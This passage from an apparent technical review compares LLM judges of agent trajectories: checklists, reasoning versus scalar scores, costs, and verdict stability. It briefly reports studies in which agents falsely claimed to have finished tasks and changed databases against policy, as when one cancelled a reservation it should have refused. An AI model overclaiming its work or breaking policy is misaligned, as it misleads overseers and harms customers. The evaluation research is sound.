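| Shopping | 21.7% | 26.1% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Content management | 22.9% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 31.4% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Reddit | 19.1% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| GitLab | 34.4% | 40.6% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 56.7% |
| Maps | 19.4% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 19.4% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Average of the sites | 23.5% | 34.3% | 40.5% | 31.9% | 40.7% | 47.0% |

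Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised both averages by only about one point, so most of WebArbiter's benefit comes from its training rather than from having more actions to choose from. WebArbiter's advantage over Web-Shepherd is largest on the shopping site. On the more standardized content-management tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 16 of 35 with Web-Shepherd and 15 with WebArbiter, while GPT-4o completed 15 with either.

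On GitLab, WebArbiter barely changed GPT-4o's success rate, while Web-Shepherd lowered it. One of the researchers' examples shows how a checklist can cause such a drop. The user wanted to create a milestone, and the page had an "Issues" menu that led there directly. Web-Shepherd favored a detour because its checklist included finding the option under "Project information". That item described a route instead of the result the user wanted, which was a new milestone with the right dates.

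The comparison is also flawed because the researchers took Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper instead of running it again. Those percentages correspond to all 165 tasks, while WebArbiter's correspond to 155. On maps, for example, WebArbiter's 38.5% is 10 of 26 tasks, and Web-Shepherd's 35.5% is 11 of 31. The ten missing tasks alone could not reverse the overall result, because even if WebArbiter had failed them all, it would have completed 38% of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 44% with GPT-4o, compared with 35% and 39% for Web-Shepherd. But leads of about four points on 165 tasks could easily be due to chance.

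### Judging whole trajectories

The tests so far concern the next action, but *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on whole trajectories of tool-using agents. The judge has to choose the better of two trajectories for the same request. The worse one might contain a search result the agent invented, an outdated plan or repeated attempts at a call that keeps failing. Two annotators agreed well on which trajectory was better, with κ between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task.

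Wang and colleagues tested scalar reward models, models trained to write judgments, and prompted general-purpose models. All three had serious difficulties, and their accuracy fell sharply on long trajectories, so writing a judgment did not remove this problem. The study did not include a separate checklist judge, so its results cannot be used to rank written justifications, single scores and checklists.

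On software tasks, a checklist did well when an agent wrote it after studying the code. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an expert agent explore the repository and write checklist items for each problem. A judge then scored each proposed code change against the items without running any tests. Using these scores to choose among several attempts solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified for one coding model and 40.6% for another, at least 3.5 points above the best alternative they tried. Their experiments also showed that the agent needed to explore the repository to write specific, unambiguous items.

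This result weakens the case that Web-Shepherd did poorly because it uses a checklist. Web-Shepherd writes its checklist from the user's instruction alone, so it has to guess more than an agent that has read the code. Exploring the code takes extra work, but the developer only has to run that step once per problem and can use the same checklist for every attempt.

### Finding planted faults in research agents' work

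In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice a single known fault. They took records and reports from research agents, which search for information and write long answers with citations. They then had a language model edit one place in each to introduce a fault. Two annotators checked that the edited version contained the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

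The benchmark, called REFLECT, has 472 such pairs. Of these, 140 have faults in the agent's reasoning, such as repeating a search it has already done or inventing a study. Another 132 have faults in tool use, such as choosing the wrong tool or attributing a claim to a source that does not support it. The other 200 have faults in the final report. One edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", making a correct statement about fertilizer false.

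In the main test, the judge scored the original and the edited version separately. It read the whole record or report, graded several qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, and the software averaged the grades. This is a graded rubric, not a yes/no checklist. The judge succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score:

| Judge | Reasoning faults | Tool-use faults | Report faults |
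|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | **45.7%** | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | **54.5%** | **47.5%** |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The figures in bold are the best results among all 14 judges tested. They look worse than a coin flip, but 50% is not the chance level here because a tie counts as a failure. A judge that ignored the fault and scored at random would succeed on:

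(1 − share of ties) / 2

A judge that guessed at random would succeed 20% of the time if 60% of its scores tied. Qwen3-32B's 0.0% probably means it gave both versions the same score almost every time. The best result on reasoning faults was 45.7%, or 64 of 140 pairs. On the other 76, the judge might have tied every time, which would mean it misses faults, or it might have often preferred the faulty version, which would mean it is close to guessing. The published accuracies do not show which happened.

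Some faults are also too small to affect a reasonable grade. One edit changed "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about equations. A judge that gives the report a 4 out of 5 both with and without the error counts as wrong, although few readers would object to the equal scores. The results therefore reflect how finely the judge grades as well as whether it can find faults.

Even so, detection varied by type of fault. GPT-5.4 noticed the wrong choice of tool in 10 of 11 pairs but caught only 37% of the tool-use faults in which the agent misused its sources or invented a fact. No judge caught more than 52% of these. Peng and colleagues found that the best models came close to human annotators on single checklist items in RuVerBench, but each item specified what to look for, whereas judges in REFLECT are given only general qualities to grade.

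### What helped the judges in REFLECT

The researchers then gave four judges one step or one passage at a time instead of the whole text. They also compared the rubric with a single overall score from 1 to 10. In each cell, the first figure is for judging the whole text and the second is for judging a single piece:

| Judge | Reasoning faults, overall score | Reasoning faults, rubric | Report faults, overall score | Report faults, rubric |
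|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 → 56.4% | 37.1 → 55.7% | 32.0 → 34.8% | 38.0 → 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 → 55.7% | 24.1 → 55.4% | 12.5 → 23.2% | 32.5 → 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 → 34.3% | 0.0 → 21.4% | 14.5 → 37.6% | 39.5 → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 → 25.7% | 0.7 → 20.0% | 10.5 → 25.4% | 14.5 → 34.0% |

Judging piece by piece helped in every case, often by more than 20 points. A small fault changes the score of one step more than the score of a long record. But this test is easier than real use, because the judge is already looking at the piece with the fault. A developer who doesn't know where the fault is must judge every step, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. REFLECT does not measure false alarms, since the judge only has to score one version above the other.

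The rubric raised accuracy on report faults for all four judges, by up to 33.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On reasoning faults, it helped only GPT-5.4, and only when that judge read the whole record. Most of the other changes were small losses, but Qwen3-32B lost 12.9 points when it judged single steps. The researchers suggest that grading several qualities across a long trajectory is too hard for weaker judges. This test compares formats more fairly than WebArbiter against Web-Shepherd does, because each judge used the same model with and without the rubric. Still, part of the rubric's gain may come from fewer ties, as may also be true of the checklists that Kim and colleagues tested.

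Asking a judge to reason step by step before scoring had mixed effects. When combined with a rubric, it mainly helped stronger judges find faults in reports. On trajectories, where the judge has to follow evidence across many steps, it helped only some judges.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at catching a report's drift away from the question, or an agent's failure to learn from its earlier searches, when they saw the whole text. Problems such as a repeated search or omitted evidence were easier to catch in single pieces. A developer with the budget for both could judge each step separately and then ask a few questions about the whole trajectory.

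Accuracy fell when a judge had to score the original above four to seven faulty versions instead of one, and it fell most for trajectories. Best-of-N accuracy is lower than pairwise accuracy in WebPRMBench for the same reason. Judges in *Time to REFLECT* were most accurate when they saw both versions side by side and reasoned before choosing, but these settings were also among the most expensive. They may be less accurate in ordinary use. The two versions in this test differ in only one place, so a judge can find the edit by comparing them, while two separate attempts by an agent usually differ at almost every step.

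## What reasoning before the verdict adds and what it costs

WebArbiter and its rivals differ in training, base model and format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Running the same model as a judge with reasoning switched on and off shows that effect more clearly. Several teams have done this, but mostly with chat replies, mathematics and code. None of the accuracy tests below uses agent trajectories, so applying their results to agents is an inference. REFLECT, which does use trajectories, found that step-by-step reasoning helped only some judges.

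### One model with reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small models from the Qwen3 family, which have a switch for "thinking" before the answer. The judge picked the better of two replies from RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs with known preferences. It saw each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first reply could not raise its score. The table shows accuracy without and with thinking:

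| Parameters | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0% | 44.5 → 46.6% | 47.8 → 48.1% | 51.5 → 70.3% | 51.9 → 62.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0% | 46.6 → 60.1% | 71.6 → 71.7% | 65.8 → 86.9% | 67.6 → 77.9% |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1% | 60.1 → 78.8% | 84.2 → 87.7% | 77.1 → 96.1% | 79.1 → 89.7% |

The average gain is about ten points at every model size, but small and large models gain on different categories. On ordinary chat, reasoning added 19 points for the smallest model and only one for the largest, which was already right 95% of the time. On hard chat, where the replies differ in subtle ways, it added two points for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. Reasoning seems to help when the judge makes mistakes without it and is capable enough to use it. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety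 with or without reasoning.

Thinking also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On hard chat, the thinking mode alone was right in 22.5% of cases, and the non-thinking mode alone was right in 4.0%.

For the largest model, thinking multiplied the computation by 1.8 on average. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt multiplied it by 8.2 and added only 4.5 points. Combining several verdicts tripled the computation and added 0.9 points. Providing a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points for 1.4 times the computation, not counting the computation used to write the reference.

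A rubric added 4.9 points for 1.3 times the computation. On safety, the largest model scored 95.3% with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the middle one scored 84.5% and 71.7%, but the smallest did slightly worse with the rubric. The safety rubrics explained what a correct refusal looks like and when a refusal is unnecessary. A judge without that policy may not be able to work it out by reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues did not test a rubric and thinking together, so their results don't show how much thinking adds once the criteria are explicit.

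They also checked whether irrelevant cues changed the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts. They swapped the order of the replies, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, named a supposed author, or padded the worse reply with repetition. Across six such tests, average consistency rose from 85% to 91% with thinking. The largest gain was against padding, from 73.9% to 83.5%. But on hard chat, naming an author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking than without.

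### Where reasoning helps and where it misleads

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, a different team from the one behind WebArbiter, ran a similar test with larger models and more benchmarks. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with objectively right answers. Accuracy in their evaluation rose with reasoning at every size:

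| Parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Tokens generated, relative to no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

Reasoning before the verdict improved accuracy most in mathematics and code. The gains were small on safety and factual knowledge, where reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. The smallest model gained the most, but the benefit did not shrink steadily with size, since the 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the 4-billion-parameter one.

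Two of their cases show how reasoning can help or hurt. One mathematics problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the answer is 8. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the reply with the more detailed explanation, although it miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. When the judge reasoned first, it did the calculation and chose the correct reply.

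The other case was a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge chose correctly without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it settled on the wrong answer to the question, then criticized the better reply for disagreeing and for not explaining why one tuning fork is better than another. Reasoning lets a judge check a reply, but a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may check it against its own wrong answer.

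Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning before the verdict takes less than twice the computation for a 4-billion-parameter model, including the computation for reading the prompt. Zhang and colleagues report about six times the tokens, but they count only the tokens the judge generates. Most of the difference comes from what they count. Counting only the output in Jayarao's tests gives ratios between 3.6 and 7.3 for the same model.

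Both studies measure what long reasoning adds to a brief justification, rather than to a bare verdict. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the prompt for the non-reasoning mode still asks for a short explanation before the verdict. In the other study, output accounted for 16–23% of the non-thinking judge's computation, far more than a one-word answer would need.

*Reward Reasoning Model* compares judges trained on the same data and base models, some to reason first and others to give only a verdict. With 7 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 82.2% on RewardBench and the verdict-only judge 80.2%. With 32 billion, the scores were 91.2% and 90.4%. The gains in mathematics and code were much larger, at 10.5 points for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger. But the smaller reasoning judge scored 4.8 points lower than the verdict-only judge on safety, and the larger one scored 4.0 points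 lower on hard chat. The base models had already learned to reason at length, so training them to answer immediately may have put the verdict-only judges at a disadvantage.

### When a single score does as well

The strongest evidence against reasoning before the verdict comes from judges that are told exactly which quality to assess. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned written human feedback into about 33,000 examples, each labelled with whether a reply met one principle, such as clarity or accuracy. They trained one judge to answer yes or no immediately and another to reason first. For both judges, the score was the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

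| Test | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 85.3% | 80.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| PrincipleBench | 91.6% | 83.8% |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small differences in content when the style varies. PrincipleBench has 487 pairs of replies in which three annotators agreed that one reply met a stated principle and the other did not. On PrincipleBench, the judge that answered immediately scored 7.8 points higher than the reasoning judge. It took less than 0.1 seconds per task, compared with more than 10 seconds for the reasoning judge.

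Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models concentrate too much on correctness, because developers train them on mathematics and code. That doesn't explain everything, since the reasoning judge also did worse on accuracy of information, scoring 84.0% against the immediate judge's 89.4%. The base models may also matter, since the immediate judge used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the reasoning judge used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

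The same experiments suggest that stating the criterion can matter more than reasoning about it. A conventional scalar model trained on similar data, without stated criteria, scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. Scores were 5.1 and 7.4 points higher with a stated criterion, and another 2.6 and 5.1 points higher when the judge also reasoned. Reasoning still helped on both benchmarks, where the judge often has to work out which reply is correct.

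In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same set of about 43,000 examples. They also built a combined judge called LatentRM, which writes an evaluation and then scores each reply numerically with a separate layer. Training rewards evaluations that help this layer rank the replies correctly.

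| Test | Scalar model | Reasoning, then a written score | Reasoning, then a scoring layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the training set (Kendall's τ) | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.712 |
| RM-Bench | 75.7% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| PPE Correctness | 65.8% | 64.0% | 72.1% |

(Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.)

The scalar model beat the ordinary reasoning judge on familiar data but lost to it on RM-Bench. On PPE Correctness, which contains problems with checkable answers, the reasoning judge was 9.5 points ahead on one set of mathematics problems, but 9.5 points behind on programming and 11.8 behind on following instructions. So even reasoning's advantage on code does not hold for every judge. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

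The combined judge did best on all three tests, which suggests that the reasoning judge was weaker partly because it gave its score as text. A developer who wants to rank attempts can therefore let a judge reason first and then take a continuous score.

Scalar models also do well on some public benchmarks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, at 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench. A version of the reasoning judge RM-R1 with four times as many parameters scored 90.9% and 83.9%. In *Think Twice* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter scalar model scored 95.1% on RewardBench but only 70.9% on RM-Bench.

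A lead on RewardBench may also disappear when the judge has to select from many candidates. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports that an older scalar model from the Skywork series beat the paper's 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge on RewardBench, 94.3% to 91.2%. But when each judge picked one of 32 answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, the reasoning judge chose a correct answer 77.4% of the time and the scalar model 55.8%.

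These results favour a single score when the cases resemble the training data, or when the criterion is explicit and the judge can easily recognize whether it is met. They favour reasoning when the judge has to calculate or verify something, or when the worse reply has the more polished style. If the same pattern holds for agents, a judge should gain more from reasoning when it has to add up several purchases or decide whether a later action undid an earlier one, and less when it can find the answer on a single page. A developer would have to test this on trajectories.

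### Sending only some cases to the reasoning mode

Since reasoning helps on some cases and not on others, a developer can try to use it selectively. *Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes a method called RACER, which trains a small network, the router, to choose a mode for each case:

1. Both modes judge about 40,000 reply pairs with known preferences. The software records whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.
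2. An embedding model turns the prompt and the two replies into lists of numbers that represent their content.
3. The router reads these numbers and outputs the probability of using the reasoning mode.
4. Training maximizes the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a budget C, where a verdict without reasoning costs 1.
5. In use, the router sees a new case and only the chosen mode runs.

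To enforce the budget, training puts a price on cost, written λ, and maximizes:

average correctness − λ · (average cost − C)

λ rises when the router goes over budget and falls when it has budget left. The router should use reasoning when the expected gain in accuracy is greater than λ times the extra cost, ignoring a term that keeps some randomness in the choice. If λ is 0.02 and reasoning costs 5 units more, it has to add more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The router should therefore use reasoning for a mathematics case where it would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 55% to 90%, but not for a simple chat case where the chance would rise from 90% to 93%.

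The method also prepares for new cases that differ from the training data, by giving more weight to the cases that went wrong:

weight ∝ exp((average correctness − correctness of this case) / τ)

Correctness is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A smaller τ makes the adjustment stronger. With τ = 1, as in the main tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. A similar formula can give more weight to cases that need long reasoning, but the researchers did not use it in those tests. This second formula matters more when new cases may need longer reasoning and exceed the budget.

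On data like its training set, the router matched the accuracy of constant reasoning at about half the cost. In a test with two related 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the ordinary model was right 67.3% of the time at a relative cost of 1, and the reasoning model was right 79.9% of the time at 4.12. The router reached 80.4% at 2.45, about 40% less than the cost of constant reasoning. Choosing the mode at random gave 75.0% at 2.88. The router could slightly beat constant reasoning because it avoided using reasoning on some of the cases that reasoning gets wrong.

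Asking the judge whether it needed to reason did not work, because the Qwen3 models answered yes in at least 99.5% of cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) instead has the model generate five answers in parallel, and decides whether it should reason by comparing their agreement with a threshold of 0.8.

These savings would be much smaller on long trajectories, because RACER reduces the number of tokens the judge writes but not the number it reads. The router's embedding model would also have to read the whole record, and in the main tests it had 4 billion parameters, as many as one of the judges. The reported savings are based only on the judge's tokens.

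### The cost of judging 1,000 long trajectories

Formulas in the appendix to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* allow a comparison between the computation for reading and for writing. If a judge reads L tokens and writes T, they simplify to:

writing / reading = (T / L) · (1 + (T − 1) / ((4 + 2r)d + 2L))

Here d and r describe the dimensions of the model. For a 50,000-token trajectory and a 1,000-token justification, the last fraction is below 0.01 whatever the model's size, so the justification adds about 2% to the computation.

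It adds more to the bill, because providers usually charge more for output. Suppose a provider charges $1 per million tokens read, $5 per million written, and $0.10 per million for input it has stored from an earlier call. These prices are invented, as is the assumption that each of ten checklist calls writes 100 tokens. Ignoring the short instructions, judging 1,000 trajectories would cost:

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
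|---|---|---|---|
| One scalar pass | 50 million | 1,000 | $50 |
| One call with a 1,000-token justification | 50 million | 1 million | $55 |
| Ten checklist calls without caching | 500 million | 1 million | $505 |
| Ten checklist calls with caching | 50 million new, 450 million stored | 1 million | $100 |

The justification adds 10% to the cost of a single score. Reading the trajectories accounts for $50 of the $55 total, so a judge that costs half as much per token read would save $25. Dropping the justification would save $5, or $2.50 if it were dropped for only half the trajectories. A small trained scalar model may be much cheaper because it costs less per token read, but a small reasoning judge would also be cheaper for that reason.

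Caching reduces the checklist's cost by about 80% if the trajectory comes before the item in the prompt and each call is made before the stored copy expires. The saving would be smaller if the provider charged extra for storage. Putting all ten items into one call would cut the cost to about $55, but some judges in RuVerBench became much less accurate on coding trajectories when they checked several items at once.

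If the judge also produced 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per trajectory before its visible justification, and these were billed as output, they would add $50 and bring the total to $105. Developers therefore need to include hidden reasoning tokens when they estimate costs.

When inputs are short, most of the cost comes from writing the justifications. If the judge reads only 1,000 tokens per case, reading 1,000 cases costs $1 and writing the justifications costs $5, so the total is six times the cost of asking for single scores. This is why reasoning looks so expensive in tests on chat replies.

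Time can matter more than money when a judge checks each step during a live run. Checking 121 steps one after another would take about 12 seconds with a judge that answers immediately and 20 minutes with one that reasons first, at the speeds Wang and colleagues report for their two judges. Web pages and screenshots take longer to read than chat replies, so both times would probably be higher for an agent. A developer could use the faster judge for most steps and reserve reasoning for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying for the ticket.

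## How stable the judgments are

A judge may change its verdict when a developer runs it again, swaps the order of two attempts or rewords the rubric. None of these actions affects the quality of the attempts, so a developer can detect this kind of instability without human labels.

### Four tests and the formats that can fail them

| Test | What the developer does | An inconsistent result |
|---|---|---|
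| Repetition | Judges the same input twice | The ticket attempt passes once and fails once |
| Order | Compares two attempts, then swaps them | The judge picks whichever attempt comes first |
| Scores against comparisons | Scores two attempts separately, then compares them directly | A scores higher than B, but the judge prefers B |
| Cycles | Compares three attempts in all pairs | The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |

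A scalar reward model with fixed weights passes all four tests. It repeats the same calculation each time, so its score for an attempt doesn't change, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. It scores one attempt at a time, so order doesn't matter. It cannot produce a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. But it can be consistently wrong, for example by giving the non-refundable ticket 0.81 every time.

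A checklist judge or a reasoning judge that scores one attempt at a time can fail the repetition test, and its scores can conflict with direct comparisons. If the software scores each attempt once and keeps the result, the scores cannot form a cycle unless the software treats close scores as ties. For example, if attempts A, B and C score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 and the margin for a tie is 0.06, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

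A pairwise judge can fail every test of stability. Its preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles are a particular problem in a knockout tournament such as WebArbiter's, because the draw decides the result: whichever of the three attempts skips the first round always wins.

### Judging the same input again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from the servers, where rounding can depend on which other requests are running at the same time.

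*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges of chatbot replies ten times each at temperature 0. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts, concentrated in roughly one comparison in eight, where its verdict changed about 40% of the time. These flips mostly cancel out in averages, and Gemini's list of the best models stayed the same in all ten runs. For the noisiest judges, two versions of Claude Sonnet, the top three or top five models differed about half the time when two runs were compared.

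Judges of agents can also be very repeatable when the question is narrow. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an agent had not covered all the files it was supposed to. It judged each run eight times, deciding whether the agent had admitted this, failed to mention it or falsely claimed to have finished. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

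Judges are less consistent when they name the exact step where an agent went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested each judge three times on each of 20 trajectories. Two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer all three times for most trajectories, but GPT-5.5 and o3 did so for fewer than half.

For checklist items, probabilities can show which verdicts might change if the judge is run again. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a fast model that returns the probability that an item is met. On one set of items, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once in five passes. Every change was on an item whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, so a developer could have a person judge the items in that range.

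### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which agents served simulated airline and retail customers. When run twice, the judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database on only 56.2%. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the judge reads the conversation, not the database.

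Human annotators labelled 120 of the episodes and found 11 in which the agent changed the database when the policy did not allow it. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation when it should have refused, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these episodes, depending on the setup, and giving it the policy or the full transcript did not help. A judge built on a stronger model still passed six. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

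A simple rule also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened. But the rule used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a live service would not have that key.

### Swapped answers in SAGE

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test of consistency that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs per question. The judge compares every pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. SAGE then calculates two measures:

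intra-pair instability (IPI) = pairs whose two verdicts contradict each other / 15

weak total order violation (TOV) = the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to fit one ranking, with ties allowed

The answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability. Those in the hard set all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality, as candidates in best-of-N selection often are. The table shows IPI for some of the 13 judges. The last column comes from a second test, in which the judges had to give a verdict without an explanation.

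| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Hard set, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

Even the most stable judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on a quarter of the hard pairs. Most of these contradictions probably came from the order of the answers rather than random noise. In a separate check, a single verdict matched the judge's most common verdict for the same input at least 97% of the time, and noise at that level would cause contradictions in at most about 6% of pairs.

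People had an IPI of 0.145 on a sample of the easy set and 0.332 on a sample of the hard set. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures also include disagreement between people.

TOV mostly measures the effect of order again, although it is meant to detect wider contradictions such as cycles. Each pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one verdict changed, whatever the final ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, this accounts for 0.250 × 15 = 3.75 changes per question, out of a TOV of 4.08. A developer who wants to count cycles would do better to combine the two orders into one verdict per pair first.

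### What explanations and fixed criteria do for stability

Without an explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less stable on the easy set, but only 7 did on the hard set. The researchers conclude that weaker models need the explanation on hard pairs, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3 fit this conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the least stable judges, also improved without an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed very little, perhaps because it reasons before its visible answer whether or not it has to explain. A developer can't predict the effect from a model's general ability and has to test it.

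Judgments were also more stable when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, with IPI falling by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. This suggests that judges sometimes change their criteria from one pair to the next. WebArbiter's criteria can change in this way because it writes new ones for every comparison.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

*TrustJudge* counts a conflict when a judge scores one reply higher but doesn't pick it in a direct comparison, or gives two replies equal scores but doesn't call them a tie. With scores from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B's judgments conflicted on 23.3% of pairs of chatbot replies, and GPT-4o's on 28.0%.

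A coarse scale causes many of these conflicts between scores and direct comparisons. If two attempts deserve a 3.6 and a 4.4, a judge limited to whole numbers gives both a 4. A direct comparison picks the better one, which counts as a conflict.

The remedy is to ask for a score out of 100, take its expected value and convert that back to the five-point scale. For Llama 3.1 70B, conflicts fell to 17.1% with expected values alone, 17.9% with a finer scale alone and 14.9% with the full method. GPT-4o still had conflicts on 22.6% of pairs, so the coarse scale is only part of the problem.

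TrustJudge also changes how the software combines comparisons. The usual method compares two replies in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. Most contradictions among three replies involve such ties, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities from both orders and picks the largest total, as in this invented example:

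| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The usual method would record a tie here, but TrustJudge picks A because the judge preferred A more strongly in one order than it preferred B in the other. Among groups of five replies, the share with at least one cycle or contradictory tie fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is automatic, because fewer ties leave fewer chances for contradictory ones. Accuracy also rose slightly for the Llama model, from 80.4% to 81.6%.

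Training a model to reason does not guarantee consistency. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, had conflicts on 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge.

### What voting can fix

A developer can also run a judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of three is right is:

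p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Five votes give 0.942. But repeated runs of one judge share many of its errors. Suppose the judge is always right on 60% of attempts, always wrong on 15%, and right 80% of the time on the other 25%. Its accuracy on a single run is still 80%, but voting helps much less:

| Votes | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
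| 3 | 89.6% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 85.0% |

This is probably why the gains in RuVerBench flattened after three to five votes. The judge that Im tested would gain even less. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so voting could change at most about 1.8% of its verdicts and raise its agreement with the database check from 56.2% to 58.0% at best.

Zhang and colleagues sampled between 1 and 32 judgments from WebArbiter. Accuracy rose with the number of samples for both the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions, moderately on pairs and much more in best-of-N selection. They plot these gains but don't give the values. The larger gain in best-of-N selection is expected, because if errors are independent, raising pairwise accuracy from 89% to 91% would raise best-of-N accuracy from 63% to 69%. The amount of computation also rises quickly, because choosing among five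 actions with 32 judgments per comparison takes 128 judgments.

Votes from different models help more if the models make different mistakes. In SAGE, a panel of three weaker models lowered the IPI from 0.133 for its best member to 0.116 on the easy set, but only from 0.415 to 0.400 on the hard set. Votes from related models may add little. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other much more often than with the other judges, so counting them as two independent votes would overstate the evidence.

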